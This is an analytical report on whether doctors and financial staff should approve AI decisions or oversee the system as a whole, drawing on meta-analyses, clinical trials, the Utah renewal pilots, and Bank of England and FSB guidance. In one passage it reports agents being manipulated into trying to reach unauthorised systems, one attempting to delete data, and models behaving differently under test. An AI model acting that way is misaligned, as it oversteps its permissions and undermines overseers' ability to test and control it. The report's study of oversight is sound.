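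In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel imagines a model that is right 99.9% of the time. Such a model would make 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrected half of those errors would still do net harm by wrongly overriding more than 5 of the 9,990 correct answers, which is only about one in 2,000.

None of the systems above came close to 99.9%. Microsoft's was wrong in about 17% of the published cases, so a doctor who corrected half of its errors could wrongly override 10% of its correct answers without lowering overall accuracy. A doctor who corrected only a fifth of the errors could override about 4%. The lower rate may be more realistic for such hard cases, because the doctor must find the right diagnosis as well as reject the wrong one. Emanuel is therefore right about a near-perfect model, but if a model is merely much better than doctors, whether review does harm depends on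 how many errors they correct and how many correct answers they override.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The argument is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple formulas, like those now used for credit scores, predicted outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

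Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview. This weakens the argument that human review helps because people pick up soft information in conversation. An interview can reveal something important, but it can also give the expert a vivid impression that outweighs better evidence.

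Meehl accepted that there are exceptions. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but you know they have just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula. But experts see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula overturned more correct predictions than wrong ones. They also suggested that clinicians might do better if they overruled it less often, so the finding supports strict limits on overrides at least as well as it supports removing the clinician.

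Those formulas were used for a narrow task with fixed inputs, whereas a language model may question the patient, choose the tests and write the plan. The model can therefore use far more of what the expert knows, so it may miss fewer of the unusual facts that should change a prediction. It can also go wrong in more ways than a formula that adds up ten numbers.

### How far the chess comparison goes

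People who hold this view often cite chess. Medical Economics reports that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and that an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers.

Those dates only partly support Emanuel and colleagues' claim that a person makes a better machine worse. They suggest that some people could still improve a computer's play for years after computers had become better than people, but they also show that this kind of help doesn't always last.

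The argument for removing the doctor depends on showing that AI is "consistently" better, which is harder in medicine than in chess. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and nobody disputes who won. Developers can run millions of games and find out quickly whether a person's changes help. A doctor may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right, and experts may disagree even then. The patient may also have left out the symptom that matters, or may care more about avoiding side effects than about living longer.

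Adjusting insulin is more like chess than choosing a cancer treatment is, because the software has a clear target and blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose is working. A clinic could compare the software alone with the software plus a doctor and find out within months whether the doctor helps. The same comparison would take much longer for cancer treatment, where patients want different things and the results take years.

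## The view that people should oversee the system instead of each decision

Even if a clinic found that a doctor added nothing to its insulin software, someone would still have to decide which patients the software could treat, notice if its doses started to go wrong, and switch it off if they did. A third group thinks most human effort should go into this kind of work. In their view, people remain responsible for everything the AI does, but should supervise the system as a whole and approve individual decisions only when there is a particular reason to.

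In finance, supporters of this view base their argument mainly on how many decisions AI will make and how quickly. The view doesn't depend on whether doctors or AI models are more accurate.

### Too many decisions to approve

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made this argument in a speech to central bankers at Sintra in June 2026. She was discussing AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the existing rules were not designed for such agents, and that having a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic".

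If AI agents made 100,000 payments a day through one bank and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the bank would need about 100 people doing nothing else. Most of them would rarely see a payment worth stopping.

Breeden was partly talking about the future. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and shopping agents mostly recommend purchases that a person then makes. But at three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agents already challenged the idea of a human in the loop. They also had doubts about model risk management, the procedures that British and American regulators already expect banks to use to validate, monitor and challenge their models. Validators have traditionally tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and participants thought this was no longer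 workable for the most complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits.

The Bank of England also runs a consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members expected human approval to come under more strain as agents move from back-office work to dealing with markets. One member warned that errors may become hard to detect, so firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time instead of its outputs. Hard-to-detect errors are also a problem for overseeing the system, since a monitor has to recognise them too. By May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, were suggesting that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop, as Alexander reported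 in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

Many of the firms in these discussions would save money by employing fewer reviewers, but they are right that there are too many payments for people to check each one. The same isn't true of every financial decision. A mortgage lender with 50 applications a day could have someone read them all.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

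The FSB published a draft of 12 recommended practices in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. All are voluntary, and four cover governance of the whole organisation while eight cover management of particular AI systems.

In its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board recommends "appropriate and effective human oversight" as the tenth practice. The oversight should suit how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. It is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should therefore help staff understand the model's limitations, reward careful reviewing, learn from overrides and check whether the overseers are effective. After a system goes live, the people monitoring it should not be the ones who built it.

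Approving every decision is only one form of oversight in the FSB's draft. The FSB thinks it may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. In other cases, people might step in only when the model has low confidence, or set limits for a highly autonomous system. Customers could also appeal decisions. For agents that handle money, the FSB suggests human approval above a certain value, and it tells firms to investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends.

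The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, broadly supported the draft but asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. GFMA (2026) argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automated alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work better than manual steps that add nothing. It also wanted regulators to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step is documented. This approach would save its members money, but it is also true that a reviewer who approves every decision adds cost without changing any of them.

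The final version gives people a somewhat larger role than the draft did. In it, the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", which GFMA had opposed. It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

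So the FSB still wants approval of individual decisions, but only for the actions that need it, and it leaves firms to work out which those are.

### Setting limits, testing and stopping

A limit works best when ordinary software enforces it. A bank can instruct an agent never to transfer more than £1,000, but the agent may misread the instruction, or a fraudster may persuade it to make an exception. If the payment software itself rejects larger transfers, the limit holds whatever the agent decides. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June call this kind of limit an execution boundary. The bank would also need a cap on the daily total, because the agent could otherwise make a thousand bad transfers of £999.

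Before release, staff can try to make the agent break its limits. One life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) says the FSB's final report includes this case. Consortium members also recommended wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad events to see how its systems respond to unfamiliar data.

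Tests also have limits. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and GFMA pointed out that a system's capabilities may change after release. Firms therefore have to keep monitoring the system and be able to stop it.

Financial markets have long used circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when some measurement crosses a preset limit. This means nobody has to decide during a crash whether prices are falling for a good reason. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the trading day is nearly over.

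A kill switch lets someone shut down a particular system, such as a trading algorithm that has started placing orders it shouldn't. The shutdown has to be quick. In 2012 faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

Breeden thinks markets full of AI agents may need similar guardrails, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could all sell at once. Each firm might then see its own agent behaving as intended and have no reason to switch it off. Regulators would have to look at the market as a whole. The Bank of England is running simulations with other central banks to learn which features of agents' design lead to such herding.

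Stopping an AI system can also do harm. Consortium members worried in February that existing kill switches may be too slow to stop agents, and that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system. The FSB's draft also allows for people to take back control in stages. This works only if enough people can still do the job. If a lender's model handles 5,000 applications a day, ten loan officers can't take over, especially if they haven't assessed an application by themselves for years.

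### How much a clinical AI may do

Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale of autonomy for medical AI in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November. The table adds an invented example for each level, using a patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Shows the patient's recent readings |
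| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests renewing the prescription |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Writes the renewal, which a doctor approves |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval for each case | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy if the patient meets certain conditions |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts it over time | Changes the drug or dose as readings change |

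A3 is the first level without a human in the loop. A level applies to one task in one workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for renewing a prescription and at A1 for starting a new one. For each task, Liu and Liu want a record of what the AI may do and under what conditions, and evidence that it can do so safely in that setting. If the conditions no longer hold, the AI should not act, or the hospital should move the AI down a level or suspend it.

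Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some systems. Their examples show how to classify a system, but can't show that any system is safe at A3.

Someone also has to decide when a system may move up. In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors improve on AI, so it seems people can agree to supervise the system without settling that question.

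States already supervise doctors by licensing them, and a licensed doctor doesn't need a second doctor to approve each prescription. A regulator could similarly license an AI for certain tasks and withdraw the licence if it did them badly. But an AI can change much faster than a doctor, because its developer can replace the model overnight. Its licence would probably have to name the version or require new tests after a significant update.

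### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is already trying something close to A3. In January 2026 it announced a 12-month pilot in which AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, carries out routine prescription renewals for maintenance drugs taken by people with chronic conditions. It was the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

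The patient pays $4 and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history. If the AI approves the renewal, it sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy. If not, the patient can talk to a doctor by video. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the AI did not approve a renewal for the reporter, who had recently refilled the same prescription.

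A second pilot, with the company Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs. They include SSRIs (a common type of antidepressant), bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine, according to ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care*. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must be stable, already have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

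Doctors review less as the Legion pilot goes on. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out three stages:

1. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time.
2. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the event and must agree more than 99% of the time.
3. Reviewers then check a random sample every month.

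On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI is at A2 in the first stage and A3 afterwards. Doctronic's pilot also has stages, but accounts of them differ. Healthesystems describes review in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random check of about 10%. With ten classes of drug, the second version would have doctors approve 2,500 renewals in advance instead of 250.

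Legion's thresholds allow at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 cases and 9 in the next 1,000. This is a reasonable way to catch an AI that is often wrong, but a poor way to catch rare mistakes. If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none occurs in the first 250 cases and a 29% chance that none occurs in all 1,250. If it then handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors check a tenth of them, the doctors would see such an error about once every ten months.

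The thresholds set when doctors can review less. It is less clear what would make them return to reviewing every renewal, which they might need to do if the AI or its patients changed. The published triggers for human review concern individual patients. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Both companies send the state monthly reports comparing the AI's decisions with doctors', but neither company's results appear to be public.

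The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". This problem could easily go undetected in agreement rates, because a doctor might reasonably approve each renewal while the patient goes three years without anyone asking whether a better drug exists.

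Doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so the programme may be no worse than ordinary care in this respect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) made a similar comparison. In considering whether Doctronic should have to see patients' health records, it looked at the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Even if ordinary care has the same fault, the state could still address the board's worry with a simple cap on how many times in a row the AI can renew a drug before a clinician sees the patient.

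### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring works well when mistakes show up quickly. As a rough guide, the number of extra errors before anyone reacts is

*N* × *d* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of decisions a month, *d* is the rise in the error rate, and *T* is the number of months before someone notices and acts.

Suppose a fraud model screens a million payments a month, and an update makes it wrongly block an extra 0.1% of them. So many customers complain that the bank reverses the update after two days, when the model has wrongly blocked about 67 extra payments. A mortgage model approves only 1,000 loans a month, but if an extra 1% of them will go bad and the bank takes 18 months to notice, the model will have approved 180 extra bad loans.

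Having a loan officer approve each mortgage would help if the officer could spot bad loans at the time, but the officer also has to wait 18 months to find out which approvals were mistakes, and so has had little chance to learn what a bad loan looks like. Because slow feedback weakens oversight of both the system and each decision, a cautious bank might make fewer loans with a new model until the first results come in.

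Some errors, such as refusing good borrowers, never show up in the results. The bank could look for them by lending to a small random group of applicants the model would refuse, at the cost of some bad loans.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare kidney condition, and a renewal AI is wrong for 20% of them but only 0.5% of other patients. In 1,000 cases, it would make about two errors among the ten patients with the condition and five among the other 990. With seven errors in total, it would pass Utah's 99% test. Reviewers could check extra cases from the small group, but only if they already suspected that the condition affected the AI's accuracy.

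Monitoring also usually comes too late to help the person who receives a wrong decision. That is a good reason to keep requiring human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse, provided the reviewer can catch enough of the errors.

Other errors can spread slowly through many firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms' results, as consortium members noted in June. A bank that sees slightly more bad loans than usual may blame the economy when every lender that uses the same model has the same problem. To detect such errors, firms would have to share results with each other or with a regulator, and members suggested that firms start doing so voluntarily.

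This view assumes that somebody monitors the system. A November 2026 review of 12 studies of clinical AI in real use found no formal, continuing oversight by clinicians. Hospitals may supervise their systems in ways that published studies leave out. But a hospital that stops requiring a doctor's approval without first setting up monitoring leaves its patients with neither safeguard.

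## Whether clinicians improve on the model alone

If a hospital lets a model act without a doctor's approval, its patients lose any benefit the doctor's review would have added. Measuring that benefit requires results on the same cases from the clinician alone, the model alone, and the two together. Many studies don't test the model alone, so they can show that AI helps doctors but not whether a doctor's review improves the model's decisions.

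### The average over 106 experiments

The meta-analysis that Emanuel and colleagues rely on has all three. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Medicine was only one of the subjects. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or crowdworkers paid to do small online tasks.

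Because the experiments measured performance differently, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much scores typically vary between participants), with a correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

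Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval for the effect size −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working without AI, with an average effect size of 0.64.

Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. The pair outperformed both when people were better than AI, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54 but still did much better than people alone.

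In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
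| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI made 27 errors per 100 cases. The people identifying birds reached 90% accuracy, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors (63%). The people judging hotel reviews introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they corrected.

AI now beats doctors in most tests of diagnosis, so this pattern suggests that doctors working with AI would diagnose less accurately than AI alone. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

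The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the pair. Researchers choose the better of the person alone and the model alone after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. In a small experiment, the higher of the two scores is partly luck, so the standard is a little too high. That may explain some of the average loss, but it can't explain why pairs gained where people did better than the model.

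*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the meta-analysis's result to the design of the experiments. It re-analyses all 74 papers and argues that most gave people too little chance to learn how to use the AI's advice. Someone who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong can't learn when to overrule it. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but many doctors face the same problem because their feedback is slow.

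### Newer reviews

Few of the 106 experiments can have used language models, because the search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release. The same team's updated review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the gap to 0.20. Hardly any of the papers were in the earlier meta-analysis, so these results are close to an independent confirmation.

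Pairs of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This could be a reason to divide the work instead of having a person check all of it, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Reviews limited to medicine are less precise. In 2025 Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the two together outperformed either one alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

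Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked only at language models and found ten eligible studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Together they suggested that clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as accurate as clinicians alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain in accuracy. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of about 5 points. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always do better than the AI.

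### Trials of diagnosis

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases to work through in an hour, and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

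Access to GPT-4 gave doctors almost none of the advantage the model had on its own. But about a third of them had never used generative AI, and nobody had adapted GPT-4 for the task.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the second problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They tested 70 doctors on the same six cases with the same scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list their disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. They assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Their first answers also gave the score for doctors alone.

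Doctors averaged 75% alone, 85% when the AI went first, and 82% when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87%. The trial was too small to show whether the order affected the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher than those who saw it second.

The new design probably helped, but it may not explain all of the improvement. Only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, so prior experience may also have helped. Those who saw the AI's output second also got another look at each case, and no group revised its answers without AI, so the effect of the second look can't be separated from the effect of the AI.

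Even with this design, doctors working with the AI scored no higher than the AI alone. Among doctors who saw the AI's answer after giving their own, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These figures show how often the AI improved or worsened a doctor's answer, but a hospital thinking of removing the doctor needs to know how often doctors catch the AI's errors and how often they override it when it is right.

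Two smaller studies had different results. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians, AI and the two together on five cases, and again the pair scored about the same as AI alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They rated drafts that AI wrote and physicians revised clearly higher than explanations written by either alone.

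| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with standard GPT-4 (median) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Same cases, adapted GPT-4 goes first (mean) | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Same cases, adapted GPT-4 goes second (mean) | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine cases (mean points) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| Explaining end-of-life care (share rated 4 or higher) | 65% | 53% | 85% |

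The last row fits the meta-analysis, because the AI alone wasn't better than the physicians. The task was writing, which may also matter. In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs lost 0.27 on decisions but gained 0.19 on creating content, although that gain could be chance. A physician revising a draft can keep its good sentences and replace the bad ones, whereas one choosing between two diagnoses has to reject one.

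### Breast screening

The evidence from breast screening is stronger. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists also saw the software's findings while reading.

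In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In later results, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

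The MASAI trial is good evidence that radiologists using AI do better than two radiologists working without it. But the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

*Performance across different versions* reports how the software scored past mammograms from women in Norway who turned out to have cancer. The version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result.

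If radiologists had looked only at the mammograms with the top score, they would have missed about 13% of the cancers they found. But the software also gave the top score to nearly half of the women whose cancers the radiologists had missed. Radiologists and the software each seem to detect some cancers that the other doesn't, so using both might find more than using either alone. However, many healthy women also get the top score, and a radiologist who looked again at the mammograms of women with missed cancers might still have judged some of them normal.

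### Whether patients got healthier

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some would never have harmed the patient. The number of interval cancers is a better sign of whether screening works. In MASAI it was 12% lower with AI, but the researchers designed that comparison to check that AI wasn't worse, and the drop could be due to chance.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits from pairing clinicians with AI, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

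The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against Emanuel and colleagues is an important exception. It took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care there. Penda's AI Consult tool checks the medical record as they fill it in and alerts them to possible mistakes.

In an earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), doctors who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better.

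Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. In the AI group, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds that they had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

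The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions partly because the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. Adjusting for this imbalance is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing.

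The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a difference harder to detect. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient, so it might be worth using even if it prevented only a few failures per 1,000.

One reason for the small effect may be that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's responses to what it classified as serious mistakes, and rated 92% of the responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. But the clinicians had seen the patients and the experts presumably hadn't, so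 some of those decisions may have been better than the experts thought.

Ranji compares this with decades of work on healthcare quality, in which researchers distinguish structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Processes are easy to measure, and some are closely linked to better health. But hospitals have adopted other process measures on weak evidence, and such measures often miss trust, communication and unintended harm.

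The argument also applies to the case for keeping the doctor. Both the 85% that a doctor and model score together on written cases and the 87% that a model scores alone measure the process of diagnosis, rather than patient outcomes. A better diagnosis from either won't help a patient who would have recovered anyway or can't afford the medicine.

The people who want to remove the doctor arguably have more to prove. Large trials have now tested clinicians using AI in real care, while the best comparable evidence for AI alone is the small insulin trial, which measured how soon patients reached the right dose.

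### Why two sources can be worse than one

A perfectly rational doctor could never do worse by seeing the model's answer, since they could ignore it. So when a doctor using the model does worse than the model alone, or worse than they would without it, they must be combining its answer with their own judgement badly.

Clinicians can give the AI's advice too little weight. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet its advice didn't improve their accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributed this to radiologists underweighting the AI. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but did harm when the AI was unsure.

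Doctors can also treat the AI's answer as new evidence even when it is based largely on facts they have already considered. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, and cite earlier work by Rajpurkar and others as evidence that radiologists do it.

In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 of the 1,000 who are sick and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are healthy. So a patient the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease.

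If the AI then flags the same patient, the chance depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. The first row below is from Amin and colleagues, and the other two extend their example:

| Relation between the two | Sick people both flag | Healthy people both flag | Chance that a patient both flag is sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| Partly shared errors | 630 | 2,997 | 17% |
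| Identical | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

In the second row, the AI repeats 30% of the doctor's false alarms, perhaps because both react to the same harmless shadow on an X-ray. A doctor who assumes their errors are independent will think the patient is 83% likely to be sick when the real figure is 17%. If the doctor treats everyone above 50%, about five in six of these patients will get treatment they don't need. The AI's accuracy is the same in every row, so knowing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake.

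When doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues gave their own answers first, they pasted them into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list, but some of that reassurance may have come from seeing their own answers repeated.

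Amin and colleagues also work out when such a doctor is still worth having. In their model, the doctor and the AI estimate an uncertain quantity, such as how severe a disease is, and the aim is to minimise the average squared error. Let *p* be the strength of what everyone knows in advance, *h* the strength of the doctor's evidence and *a* the strength of the AI's. Strength here means precision, or one divided by the variance. Let *s* be the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. The average error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the doctor alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. For a doctor who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, it is

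1/*T* + 2*sa*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

The second term is the cost of the overlap. It disappears if the AI's evidence really is all new. With *p* and *h* both set to 1, and two-thirds of the AI's evidence already known to the doctor, the errors are:

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together, with double-counting | Together, with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
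| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.510 | 0.494 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak AI makes this doctor slightly worse. When the AI is as good as the doctor, the two together do better than either alone. With the strongest AI, the pair still does better than the doctor but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average where AI was better than people. Even a doctor with ideal weights would lower the strongest AI's error only from 0.417 to 0.415.

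These results come from a model, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in real clinics. The model also assumes that doctors never learn to weigh the AI's advice better. If training or a better display taught them to, doctors and the AI together could outperform the AI alone for longer.

On the Norwegian mammograms, a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. Its figure for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, hardly changed, at 44.5%. This suggests that the improvement overlapped with what radiologists can already do, which would make the software a stronger replacement for a radiologist but not a much more useful partner.

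## Whether clinicians notice when the model is wrong

A doctor who works with AI can score well on average and still be a poor safeguard, because the AI is right in most cases. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how often they do. Some researchers have measured this directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

### A model that starts to fail

Schlicker and colleagues studied what happens when a model that doctors believe is reliable begins to fail. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The instructions listed its validation accuracy as 96%. But the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and none for the last ten. For those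 last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The rest had to judge the recording first and could then change their answers, which should in theory stop people from simply accepting what the AI recommends. Their first answers also showed how well they did without the AI.

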